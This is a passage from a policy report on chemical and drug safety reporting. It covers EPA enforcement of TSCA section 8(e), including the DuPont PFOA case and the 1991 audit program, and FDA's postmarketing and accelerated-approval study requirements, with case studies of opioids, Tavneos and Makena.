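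The Board agreed with EPA's enforcement lawyers that section 8(e) alone would have required Elementis to report the study. But Mundt had found a statistically significant increase in lung cancer only at a cumulative dose about 20 times the lowest dose at which Gibb had found one. Under the guidance, evidence of a known harm at a higher dose is corroborative and need not be reported, so Elementis did not have to report the study. The judge had considered the study's exposure data valuable, but the Board replied that the data's value did not determine whether Elementis had to report it.

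Regulators may have lost little in this case. A public interest group eventually gave the study to OSHA, which concluded that analysing it would not add to what was known about the risk at low exposures. But the exemption lets a company decide alone whether its study is redundant, and studies of a known hazard can still help a regulator set a safe limit. EPA could narrow the exemption by changing its guidance, since the Board said that nothing in its opinion suggested the act required the exemption.

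Elementis also argued that the case was too late, because the government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty. The Board held that a new violation occurs every day until the company reports, so the five-year period restarts each day. It did not decide whether EPA could collect penalties for days outside that period.

### The 1991 Compliance Audit Program

Daily penalties discourage companies from withholding studies, but they also make late reporting more expensive. A company that found a ten-year-old study in its files in 1991 faced a theoretical penalty of $91 million if it reported the study. If EPA was unlikely to find the study on its own, the company had a strong reason not to report it.

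In February 1991 EPA offered companies a way out, the Compliance Audit Program. It wanted to obtain the studies that companies should already have submitted and to get them to search their files. A company that registered promised to carry out such a search, so EPA obtained by agreement something that section 8(e) does not require. In return, the company paid a fixed price for each study and settled all the government's civil and administrative claims about it under section 8(e):

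| Type of study | Penalty per study |
|---|---|
| Effects in humans, unreported | $15,000 |
| Any other unreported study | $6,000 |
| Study already submitted, but late | $5,000 |
| Maximum for one company | $1,000,000 |

The cap on a company's total payment mattered more than the price per study. A company reached the cap after submitting 67 human studies or 167 others, and could then submit any further studies for free. This removed the reason to hold studies back, at least for companies with many to disclose.

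Either 122 or 123 companies took part, depending on the EPA document. The best figures for a single company are DuPont's, which are in documents EPA compiled when it settled a later case against the company. DuPont listed 1,380 studies: 24 on effects in humans, 1,287 others and 69 that it had submitted late. Without the cap it would have owed $8,427,000, but it paid $1 million, or about $725 a study.

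The figure of 1,380 is two and a half times the number of notices EPA now receives from the whole industry in a year. Several companies paid the full $1 million, so each must have listed at least 67 studies. In the duty's first 14 years, companies failed to report a large amount of information, even when they had the staff to understand it.

These numbers overstate deliberate concealment. The guidance left room for honest disagreement, and a company that had reached the cap had reason to list even doubtful studies, because it then no longer had to worry about a claim over them. But the numbers also leave out all data on chemicals that had leaked into air, water and soil.

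EPA had meant to cover contamination in a second phase of the audit. When companies asked what they had to report, the agency reviewed its guidance and concluded that the part on contamination needed revision. It suspended that part in June 1991 and proposed replacements in 1993 and 1995. Companies and trade associations asked for a clearer distinction between routine releases and reportable ones. EPA decided that the new guidance would be so different that it should apply only to future information. It cancelled the second phase in 1996 and published the final guidance in June 2003. For 12 years, companies had to decide whether to report contamination using little more than the words of the act. Under the 2003 guidance, they need not report older contamination data unless something new makes it significant.

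### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont began using PFOA, one of the PFAS, in 1951 to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA is synthetic and stays in the human body for years. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers at the plant and their babies, and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. DuPont did not report this evidence to EPA, which had only animal data on the question.

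Between 1984 and 1991 DuPont also tested drinking water near the plant. In June 1991 it set a community guideline of one part per billion, although it maintained that this was provisional until February 1992. According to EPA's enforcement lawyers, DuPont then reviewed its water data, which included a reading of 3.9 parts per billion, and concluded that it did not have to notify the agency. The next month it registered for the audit.

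DuPont did not disclose the 1981 finding in the audit either. It submitted its list of 1,380 studies in October 1992, and because the penalty cap applied, adding one more would not have raised what it owed. In 1997 EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous-waste permit, and DuPont's reply again left out the 1981 data.

EPA learned of both the 1981 finding and the water tests on March 6, 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over contaminated drinking water. He had obtained DuPont's internal documents through the lawsuit and sent copies to the agency.

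EPA filed its first complaint more than three years later, in July 2004. That September, Bilott sent EPA the results of blood tests on 12 people who lived near the plant. DuPont had received the results that summer but had not reported them. The residents' PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5. EPA filed a second complaint in December. During settlement talks that winter, DuPont handed over blood tests on ten more residents and 41 boxes of documents, in which EPA found three unreported rat studies from 1997. This brought the case to eight counts, seven under section 8(e) and one under the waste permit.

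| Count | What DuPont did not report | Period | Penalty under EPA's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PFOA passing from mother to fetus | 1981–2001 | $183.8 million at the full daily rate |
| 2 | PFOA in drinking water | 1992–1996 | $1.04 million |
| 3 | The 1981 data, when EPA asked under the waste permit | 1997–2001 | $312,300 |
| 4 | Blood tests on 12 residents | 10 days in 2004 | $42,250 |
| 5 | Blood tests on 10 residents | Less than three months | Not itemised |
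| 6–8 | Three rat studies of inhaled perfluorinated chemicals | 1997–2004 | About $4.5 million together |

#### DuPont's reading of the duty

DuPont denied breaking the law. It said it had already given EPA similar data from laboratory animals, so the 1981 results merely confirmed that data and did not conclusively show a substantial risk. It also denied that the water data supported any conclusion of substantial risk.

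DuPont's argument that the data were inconclusive is weak, because EPA had told companies since 1978 not to wait for conclusive evidence. Its argument that the data only confirmed what EPA already knew resembles the one that later succeeded for Elementis, but DuPont had a harder case. EPA's 1991 reporting guide lists species among the things to compare when deciding whether evidence is corroborative, and DuPont had human data on something EPA knew of only in animals. DuPont's best point was that the finding showed fetal exposure, not injury. But EPA associated PFOA with developmental harm in animals, which makes exposure before birth an obvious concern.

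DuPont had a stronger defence on the water data. When EPA cancelled the second phase of the audit in 1996, it promised participants not to seek penalties over contamination data that "predates" the final guidance. DuPont argued that this covered everything before June 2003, when EPA issued the final guidance. EPA's lawyers replied that the promise did not cover 1991 to 1996. The judge refused to decide the point without a full hearing and wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the agreement. EPA then limited its claim to the years 1992 to 1996. EPA's slow revision of the guidance had therefore weakened its case over PFOA in tap water.

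#### The 2005 settlement

DuPont settled in 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million in environmental projects. The penalty was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained under any law, and more than ten times its previous record under section 8(e). It was still less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for Count 1 alone.

EPA explained the discount in a memo that recommended the settlement. The judge might not have agreed that DuPont's silence directly disrupted EPA's work, and no judge had ever imposed the full daily rate under section 8(e). At a thirtieth of that rate, Count 1 would have fallen to $6.1 million. The judge might also have limited penalties to the five years before the complaint, which would have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million. If DuPont had won both arguments, Count 1 would have been worth about $550,000. DuPont could also have argued that the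 entire claim was too late. The Elementis ruling would have helped EPA answer that last argument, but it came ten years later.

The larger of the two projects required DuPont to spend $5 million to find out whether nine of its commercial products break down into PFOA, using independent laboratories and a panel of outside experts. Section 8(e) could not have required DuPont to produce this new information. The other $1.25 million went to safer chemistry teaching in local schools.

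EPA believed the case would deter other companies and reported a significant rise in notices and voluntary submissions after the first complaint. Much of the voluntary material did not meet the threshold of substantial risk, so some companies may have been reporting out of caution, while others may have been disclosing risks they should have reported earlier. DuPont later paid $3.3 million to settle another 57 violations, an average of about $58,000 each.

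The bigger weakness is detection. EPA learned of the 1981 data from a lawyer for DuPont's opponents, and of the Mundt study from a newspaper. If a study exists only in a company's files, the chance of a penalty depends heavily on someone outside the agency coming across it.

### Notices that EPA did not publish or review

EPA has also been slow to use the notices that companies do send. It fell behind both in publishing them for outsiders and in reviewing them for its own staff.

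EPA publishes notices in an online database called ChemView, after removing confidential business information. One person did this work, mostly by hand, and publication stopped when that person retired in December 2018. Colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing documents about new chemicals, as the head of EPA had promised a senator. When publication resumed in January 2022, EPA (2022) explained that anyone could have requested notices from its document centre in the meantime. But a worker or researcher would have had to suspect that a notice existed before asking for it.

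By November, more than 3,300 notices from January 2019 to December 2021 had appeared in the database, according to EPA (2022). The agency said it would try to publish future notices within a week of receiving them.

The backlog of notices awaiting review lasted longer. On October 10, 2025, EPA (2025) announced that a special team had reviewed more than 3,000 of them. The team flagged 920 as high interest and sent them to the relevant parts of the agency. EPA said the backlog had grown over the previous four years. At the recent rate of 552 a year, 3,000 first notices would take more than five years to arrive, so either some had waited since before 2021 or the total includes follow-up reports.

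#### What the delay may have cost

Nobody appears to have traced a particular injury or mistaken decision to an unread notice. A flag means only that a notice may matter to somebody's work, so the 920 flagged notices are not a count of missed dangers. Notices also vary greatly in quality. Some are full laboratory reports, while others are short memos about chemicals not yet in commercial production.

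Electronic notices went straight into an internal system that EPA staff with the right clearance could search, so an assessor already studying a chemical could find them. EPA's formal risk evaluations also include a systematic search for such documents. Notices were more likely to be missed when nobody had a reason to look for them. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Tackles Early Warning Alert System for Hazardous Chemicals* (2025) noted that a notice can be the agency's first sign that a substance may be dangerous. An early warning loses most of its value if EPA reads it only after becoming concerned for some other reason.

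The unread reports probably posed the greatest risk to EPA's review of new chemicals. Companies often have no toxicity data for a new chemical, so EPA's assessors estimate its dangers from data on chemicals with a similar structure. Those data often come from section 8(e) notices. If an assessor misses one notice, EPA may underestimate the risks of several new chemicals. EPA also uses the notices to decide whether it needs to order tests.

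#### Whether notices lead to action

In its 2026 supporting statement, EPA says that notices have contributed to risk assessments, test rules, restrictions and public advisories. It also says that many companies reported responding directly to the data they submitted by warning workers and customers, revising labels, changing how they made or handled a chemical, running further studies, or stopping production temporarily or permanently.

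These claims are plausible, but EPA names no chemicals and gives no counts, so an outsider cannot tell whether such results are common. If EPA is right that companies take steps of their own, that is an important benefit, because a company that has to write down a danger for the government may decide to reduce it even if nobody at EPA reads the notice promptly.

#### Whether the fixes have lasted

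To stop the backlog of unreviewed notices from returning, EPA set up a working group to find inefficiencies, improved how it sorts new notices, and began automatically emailing staff each week about notices that may be relevant to their work. About 65 people across the agency now receive these emails. The emails should keep working better after an employee retires than the old arrangement for publishing notices did, but they show only that EPA has forwarded a notice, not that anyone has read it.

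There is no sign yet of an independent check on whether the changes have worked in 2026. In the supporting statement, EPA says it reviews all notices "shortly after receipt" but gives no waiting times. This claim is also hard to take at face value, because the statement covers notices received up to mid-December 2025, only two months after EPA announced that it had cleared more than 3,000 overdue notices.

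A small shortage of staff could quickly create a new backlog of unreviewed notices. EPA now estimates that it receives 552 notices a year, up from an earlier estimate of 343. It expects to spend about seven hours on each, or just under 4,000 hours a year, which is the work of about two full-time employees. At that rate, 3,000 overdue notices would take one person about ten years.

EPA is also rewriting its guidance, which it has not updated for more than 20 years, and has promised a draft for public comment in 2026. Lawyers see a chance to clear up the ambiguities, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026). The chemical company 3M told EPA that parts of the current guidance are confusing or out of date. In response, the agency plans to explain when companies must report results from newer test methods and how much of a chemical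 in the environment requires a notice. Companies first raised the question of amount during the audit of 1991.

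## Safety studies required after a drug is approved

Since March 2008, FDA has been able to order a company to study a serious risk of a drug that is already on sale, whereas EPA cannot use section 8(e) to make a company look for dangers in a chemical. FDA uses this power routinely. At the end of September 2024, drug companies had 1,636 open study requirements under this and three other legal powers, and 489 were off schedule. FDA does not appear to have fined any company for a late study.

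### Why Congress acted in 2007

In 1970, FDA asked for research after a drug's approval for the first time, when it approved L-dopa for Parkinson's disease on condition that the manufacturer agreed to do more studies. Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* recounts that patients and doctors were clamouring for the drug, although scientists could not predict its side effects.

For most drugs, FDA continued to rely on agreements of this kind. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* lists the three situations in which it could compel a study before 2007: when it had given a drug accelerated approval, which is based on an early indicator of benefit; when the drug's maker had put off studies in children; and when it had approved a drug on animal data because human trials of its benefit were unethical or infeasible. None of these covered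 a drug that had passed ordinary trials and then showed signs of a new danger. FDA could still ask for a study, but a company that already had its approval had little reason to agree.

FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. The next year, a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. A trial designed to measure the risk to the heart could have settled the question, but FDA had no power to order one and Merck did not complete one. In September 2004, a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

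The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act became law on September 27, 2007, and FDA's new power to require safety studies after approval took effect in March 2008. Senator Edward Kennedy had first proposed a similar power more than 30 years earlier, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Long-Term Commitments*. FDA used the power four times in April 2008. The trials it required were much like those that companies had previously agreed to do, but companies now faced consequences for not doing them.

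Companies also run trials after approval without being ordered to. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* examined drugs that FDA had approved without requiring or agreeing to any further clinical studies, and found that most of the companies' later trials tested new uses. A new use can bring new sales, while a safety study of an existing use mostly puts current sales at risk, so the drug company is in the same position as the solvent maker in the worked example.

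### How section 505(o)(3) works

The power is in section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and it works in five steps:

1. FDA identifies a permitted purpose. It can require a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to identify an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest there may be one. If the drug is already on the market, FDA must also have new safety information.
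2. FDA decides that existing surveillance will not answer the question. It already receives reports of side effects and can search large collections of insurance and health records. Before it requires a clinical trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments, it must also decide that a less demanding kind of study would not be enough.
3. The company submits a timetable. This normally has dates for the final study plan, the end of the study and the final report. FDA calls these dates milestones.
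4. The company reports on its progress every year until FDA closes the requirement.
5. If the company misses a milestone or fails to report, it is in violation of the act unless it shows "good cause". FDA decides what counts as good cause.

FDA can meet this trigger more easily than EPA could meet TSCA's old risk trigger, because a signal is enough and FDA may rely on what it knows about similar drugs. Under the last of the three purposes, FDA can order a company to look for a danger that nobody has yet observed. FDA also starts with much more information than EPA, because it has usually just reviewed the company's own trials.

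The figures for new drugs suggest that the trigger is not hard to meet. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* counted 178 requirements and commitments attached to the 49 new drugs that FDA approved in 2020. Of these, 95 were requirements under section 505(o)(3), and 30 of the 49 drugs had at least one such requirement.

FDA is less thorough about specifying the study. Herder, a researcher who interviewed FDA officials about these requirements, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that they are difficult to define at the time of approval. They tend to be short descriptions of the questions FDA wants answered, and often do not say what type of study the company should do. EPA's test orders, by contrast, specify methods in such detail that companies complain the methods don't work. Short descriptions avoid this problem, but FDA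 and the company must then settle the design after the drug has begun to earn money, when the company is in less of a hurry.

### Fines that FDA does not seem to have used

The act sets a maximum fine of $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all the violations in one proceeding. If the company continues after a written notice, the fine is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts. At the original rates, a company that ignored FDA would owe

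0.25 + 0.5 + (9 × 1) = $9.75 million

after 11 periods, and would reach the $10 million limit in the twelfth, about a year after the notice. For a drug that sells $500 million a year (an invented figure), that is about a week's revenue. A company that expected a study to cut the drug's sales by even a few per cent would find it cheaper to pay.

The act also imposes a heavier sanction by barring a company in violation from shipping the drug. But this would hurt patients who depend on the drug, so the threat is hard to believe unless they have a good substitute. According to Herder, FDA also cannot withdraw a drug's approval for the company's failure to fulfil a requirement.

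There seems to be no public record of a fine for a late safety study. FDA's annual report on these studies for fiscal year 2024, *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, says the agency "may take enforcement action" but mentions no such action. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) describes an earlier dispute, in which a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper argued that FDA was not doing enough to make companies finish their studies. FDA replied that it gives companies a chance to correct a violation before it considers a fine. Mezher mentions only one warning letter since 2012, to Merck over its diabetes drug Januvia.

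Hundreds of required studies are late at any one time, so FDA's lack of fines doesn't mean that the threat of fines keeps studies on schedule. Either nearly all the companies with late studies have good cause, or FDA is tolerating violations. Outsiders cannot tell which, because FDA counts a study as delayed "with or without good cause" in its published totals.

Herder thinks companies comply for another reason. A company often plans to apply for several uses of the same drug, one after another, so it has reason to stay on good terms with FDA, which will decide on the next one. If he is right, FDA's influence still depends, as it did before 2007, on what the company wants from it, and is weakest over a company with no further applications to make. He was surprised that most officials were acutely aware of the enforcement problems yet "fiercely defensive" of continuing to rely on these requirements.

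### What "on schedule" means

FDA gives each open requirement one of five statuses and then groups them as on or off schedule. These were the totals on September 30, 2024, for all four legal powers together:

| Status | Meaning | Requirements | FDA's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Not begun, and the planned start date has not passed | 616 | On schedule |
| Ongoing | Under way, and keeping to the original timetable or ahead of it | 346 | On schedule |
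| Submitted | FDA has the final report but has not closed the requirement | 185 | On schedule |
| Delayed | Behind the original timetable | 485 | Off schedule |
| Terminated | Stopped early, with no final report | 4 | Off schedule |

FDA reported that 70% of open requirements were on schedule. More than half of these on-schedule requirements, 616 of 1,147, were for studies that had not begun, and companies had submitted final reports for only 185. The 70% figure is easy to misread. The trade report *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) says that most manufacturers "met" their requirements and describes the 70% as studies that companies submitted on time.

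Pending studies have not reached their start dates, so they have had little opportunity to be late. Excluding the 616 pending requirements leaves 1,020, of which 489 (48%) were off schedule. The rate was somewhat lower for safety studies required under section 505(o)(3). FDA had 885 of these open, of which 334 were pending and 218 were off schedule, or 25% of the total and 40% when pending studies are excluded. The overall rate is higher largely because of overdue studies in children.

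The 48% is not the chance that a given study will run late, because any count of open studies overrepresents slow ones. A study that takes two years appears in about two annual counts, while one that takes ten years appears in about ten. FDA also measures delay against the original timetable, even when it has agreed that the company needs more time. One example it gives of a reason for more time is trouble enrolling patients, which is a real difficulty when they can get the same drug from a pharmacy.

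The "submitted" status hides some delays because it applies no matter when the final report arrived. A study that finishes three years late moves from off schedule to on schedule once FDA has the final report. So does a study that the company abandoned, provided it sent in a final report.

FDA's figures also depend on companies' reports. Annual reports were due for 750 drugs and biological products in fiscal 2024. FDA received 583 on time and 66 late, and had not received the other 101 by the end of the year. When a report is missing, FDA classifies the study by the most recent information it has, so it may count a stalled study as ongoing. For a study under section 505(o)(3), failure to report is itself a violation unless the company has good cause. FDA does not say how many of the 101 missing reports concerned such studies, or what it did about them.

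### What became of the requirements set in 2018

A better way to judge the system is to track all the requirements FDA set in one year, because slow studies then count only once. FDA publishes these figures for each year from fiscal 2018 onward. The table shows the status in September 2024 of the requirements FDA set in fiscal 2018, at least six years earlier, next to the commitments companies made that year.

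| Status in September 2024 | Requirements set in fiscal 2018 | Commitments made in fiscal 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Released | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Ongoing | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Pending | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

Companies had therefore fulfilled about a third of the requirements, and FDA had dropped a fifth. The highest share fulfilled for any year was 40%, for 2019, so the table does not support FDA's introductory statement that companies had fulfilled most of the requirements from the earlier years.

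Some of the studies were always going to take longer than six years, and 46 were ongoing or not yet due to start, so the low figure does not mean that two-thirds of them failed. But 75 studies were delayed and 64 were released, which together is more than the 112 that companies fulfilled.

Companies kept their voluntary commitments about twice as often as they met their legal requirements, probably because FDA uses the two for different kinds of studies. The requirements include studies in children that FDA lets companies postpone until it has safety data from adults, and trials of emergency drugs that nobody can run until there is an emergency. FDA also seems to have made the harder studies compulsory once it could. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that only 15% of the commitments attached to drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 were clinical studies, compared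 with 74% before the 2007 law, when "commitment" also covered compulsory studies. Most of the newer commitments concerned quality control in manufacturing, which FDA's annual report leaves out, so they do not directly explain the table. But they show that requirements and commitments are too different for a comparison to show whether legal force makes companies more likely to comply.

#### Requirements that FDA drops

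FDA can release a company from a required study if the study is no longer feasible, would no longer provide useful information, or concerns a drug whose application the company has formally withdrawn. In fiscal 2024, FDA closed 237 requirements. Companies had fulfilled 156 of them, and FDA released companies from the other 81, replacing 19 of those with revised requirements.

Many releases are presumably sensible, for example when nobody sells the drug any more or other researchers have already answered the study's question. But a company's delay can itself create grounds for release. The longer a drug is on the market, the harder it may be to find patients who will join a trial of it, and the less a result may add to what doctors already know. FDA's totals do not distinguish these releases from ones that were nobody's fault. A replacement requirement also comes with its own timetable, so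 the count of late studies no longer includes any delay under the old one.

### The studies open in September 2007

The 2007 act also requires FDA to review each year the studies that companies already owed, and to decide which to revise or eliminate. FDA calls these studies "the backlog" and treats them as a fixed list of every study, compulsory or voluntary, that was open on the day the act became law. The list contains 1,636 studies, by coincidence the same as the number of requirements open in 2024. FDA's drug centre is responsible for 1,553 of the studies on the list and its centre for biological products, such as vaccines, for 83.

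An outside contractor carried out the drug centre's first two reviews by comparing FDA's databases with approval letters, company reports and internal memos. In the first review, the contractor could not determine the status of 39 studies because FDA did not have enough documents. Another 30 studies were not in the database. In the fourth review, FDA found four more studies missing from its list, and in the ninth it found that it had released companies from 12 studies it had been counting as fulfilled. An agency cannot enforce a deadline for a study it has no record of, so before 2007 some of these companies could probably have done nothing without anyone at FDA noticing.

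The first review also showed that FDA itself caused much of the delay. In the largest group, 565 of the drug centre's studies, FDA had received a final report but not yet acted on it. Only 225 studies were classed as delayed. By the third review, reports waiting for FDA had fallen to 197 and fulfilled studies had risen from 209 to 701, but the number of delayed studies had barely changed, at 223. The early progress therefore came mostly from FDA working through reports it already had. EPA had a similar backlog of unassessed TSCA test results and substantial-risk notices.

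By the seventeenth review, which covers the period to the end of 2024, 34 of the 1,636 studies were still open, and 18 of those were delayed. FDA says it has closed 98% of the studies, but this includes studies that it released companies from doing. The drug centre released companies from 406 studies, or 26% of its total. The biological products centre released them from only two of its 83 studies and had six still open. FDA does not explain the difference. The centres regulate different products, and 83 is a small number, but the contrast suggests that the drug centre may have had more studies that were never worth doing, or that it gave up on them more readily.

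### Why a 2026 study found that companies finish most trials

A July 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* seems to contradict FDA's figures. Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues looked at 370 drugs that FDA approved from 2016 to 2023. They found 88 safety or efficacy trials that companies had to do, or had agreed to do, for 59 of the drugs (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Study*). Companies had completed 76 of these trials (86%) by the end of 2023.

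The difference arises mainly because Siebert and colleagues counted far fewer obligations. Only 16% of their drugs had a relevant trial, whereas 82% of the new drugs approved in 2020 (40 of 49) had at least one requirement or commitment, with an average of 3.6 per drug. At that rate, 370 drugs would have about 1,340 requirements and commitments, so the 88 trials are roughly one in 15. FDA's totals also include animal studies, analyses of health records and other work that is not a clinical trial.

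The trials in the sample were probably also easier to finish than most. A trial for a drug approved in 2022 or 2023 could hardly have finished by the end of 2023 unless it had started before FDA approved the drug. Many of the requirements in FDA's figures are for studies that companies have not yet designed.

The two sources also define success differently. Siebert and colleagues asked whether the company had completed the trial. FDA counts a requirement as fulfilled only when it has received the final report and told the company in writing that the work satisfies the requirement. This difference explains only part of the gap. Of the 1,839 requirements FDA set in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, it had accepted the final reports for 495 by September 2024 and was holding reports for another 110, or 33% in total.

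FDA's figures are the better guide to whether required safety studies get done, because they cover every requirement. The *JAMA Network Open* study is more useful on whether doctors and patients can see the results. By the end of 2025, companies had published results from 67 of the 76 completed trials, but the rate was lower for safety trials (75%) than for efficacy trials (94%). Al-Faruque also reported that many results took a long time to appear, and that the researchers thought stronger oversight might be necessary despite the high completion rate.

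### The opioid studies

In September 2013 FDA used section 505(o)(3) to order all makers of extended-release and long-acting opioid painkillers to study the risks of long-term use, including misuse, addiction, overdose and death. They also had to study whether prolonged treatment makes patients more sensitive to pain. Because the order covered the whole class of drugs, no manufacturer could leave the expense to a rival. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for chronic pain for years, although the trials that supported approval had generally lasted no more than a few months.

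The main results took more than a decade. At a public meeting of its advisers in May 2025, FDA presented two large observational studies, which followed patients without assigning treatments. On July 31, 2025, nearly 12 years after the original order, the agency told manufacturers to change the labels of opioid painkillers. The new labels summarise the studies' estimates of how often long-term patients become addicted, misuse the drugs or overdose, and warn more strongly that higher doses carry higher risks.

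In 2013, FDA knew that these dangers existed but not how common they were, which doctors need to know to weigh them against pain relief. The studies provided that measure. But an observational study cannot easily show whether the same patients would have done better on another treatment. FDA therefore also required a randomised trial of the benefits and risks of long-term use, so in 2025 the most important comparison had not yet been made.

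### Tavneos

The opioid requirement at least led to a label change. In a more recent case, evidence of harm arrived before the required study was finished. FDA approved Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that experts within the agency had argued against approval, partly because the manufacturer had provided only "limited safety data". FDA approved the drug anyway and required a safety study, expected to take several years, to evaluate possible side effects, including liver damage.

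By the autumn of 2025, about four years after approval, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that it considered possibly or probably due to the drug. These cases were a warning, but they could not replace the study, because a count of cases does not show how many would have occurred without the drug or how the risk compares with that of other treatments for the same diseases.

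The requirement for a later safety study had made it easier to approve the drug with incomplete data, but the company did not then provide the missing data. If FDA had insisted on the data first, patients with a serious disease would have waited longer for a new treatment, but the manufacturer would have had a strong reason to enrol patients in the study quickly. In April 2026 FDA proposed to withdraw the drug's approval. In August its database still listed the safety study as delayed.

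## Trials owed after accelerated approval, and studies of medicines in children

The maker of Tavneos owed FDA more evidence about safety, but a company with an accelerated approval must still prove that its drug helps patients at all. FDA created this route in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. A company may start selling a drug for a serious disease once early results make a benefit "reasonably likely". These results usually concern a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, which stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, FDA can withdraw the approval.

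A recent withdrawal shows the process working as intended. FDA had given accelerated approval to Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial did not show that patients taking it lived longer, and FDA withdrew the approval on September 30, 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The drug remains on sale for another use.

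FDA granted 344 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and December 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, 189 had become full approvals by then, FDA or the companies had withdrawn 45, and 110 were unresolved. Faster approval can benefit patients greatly. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life, or about three and a half months each. But if a drug turns out not to work, the harm to patients who take it grows with every year that the trial is late.

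### Makena

In February 2011, FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth. In the trial that supported approval, fewer women on Makena than on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. The researchers had not designed the trial to test whether the babies were healthier, and it did not show that they were. FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to find out.

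The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women as the first, and its result came in 2019, eight years after approval. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, describes the trial's two main measures as births before 35 weeks and an index of illness and death among newborns. Makena had no statistically significant effect on either. It also had no effect on births before 37 weeks, so the trial did not reproduce the earlier result on which FDA had based the approval.

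FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on October 5, 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing nine days later. FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 months to hold it. In the meantime Covis, which had bought the original maker, argued with the drug centre over documents and procedure.

Covis accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, but argued that the first trial was still good evidence. It said the women in the second trial had a lower risk of early birth than those in the first, and most lived outside the United States. The second trial might also have been too small to detect an effect, because few women in the placebo group gave birth early.

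This was a reasonable hypothesis, since a drug can work in one group and not another. FDA's staff tested it by looking for an effect among higher-risk women in the second trial, and found none. Covis offered a new analysis of 294 women from the same trial. The staff replied that Covis had devised the analysis after the results were known, and that its measure counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same way as live births.

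FDA's outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified a benefit. They voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show Makena to be effective. Covis wanted to keep selling the drug during a further trial. FDA staff estimated in their slides for the hearing that such a trial would take at least another ten years, and warned that keeping Makena on the market would probably hinder research on better treatments.

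FDA withdrew Makena and eight generic versions on April 6, 2023, 30 months after the proposal (FDA, 2023). According to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, it refused the maker's request for a delay. Fortune (2023) reported that FDA had never before formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In 2011 the agency had overruled the maker of Avastin, but only on the drug's use in breast cancer.

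Makena was on sale for 12 years, including more than three after the trial had failed. The maker had a financial incentive to contest the withdrawal, because it could keep selling the drug until the case ended. A hypothetical drug with sales of $100 million a year would bring in $250 million during a 30-month dispute.

### Why patients are harder to recruit after approval

A confirmatory trial usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, which may be a placebo. Before approval, joining the trial may be a patient's only chance of getting the drug. After approval, a doctor can prescribe it, while a patient who joins the trial risks not getting it. Patients already in the trial have a reason to drop out if they suspect they are on the placebo.

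FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says the problem is smaller when the trial tests the drug at a different stage of the disease from the approved use. It is worst for rare diseases, which have few patients to recruit.

The company may also be in no hurry, because it earns revenue while the trial runs and could lose all of it if the trial fails. But a successful trial makes the approval permanent, which a safety study does not do, so a company that believes its drug works has a reason to finish.

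Before Congress changed the law in 2022, about half of these trials were late. HCPLive, a medical news site, described a study of 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021. The study found that 54 had missed their deadlines.

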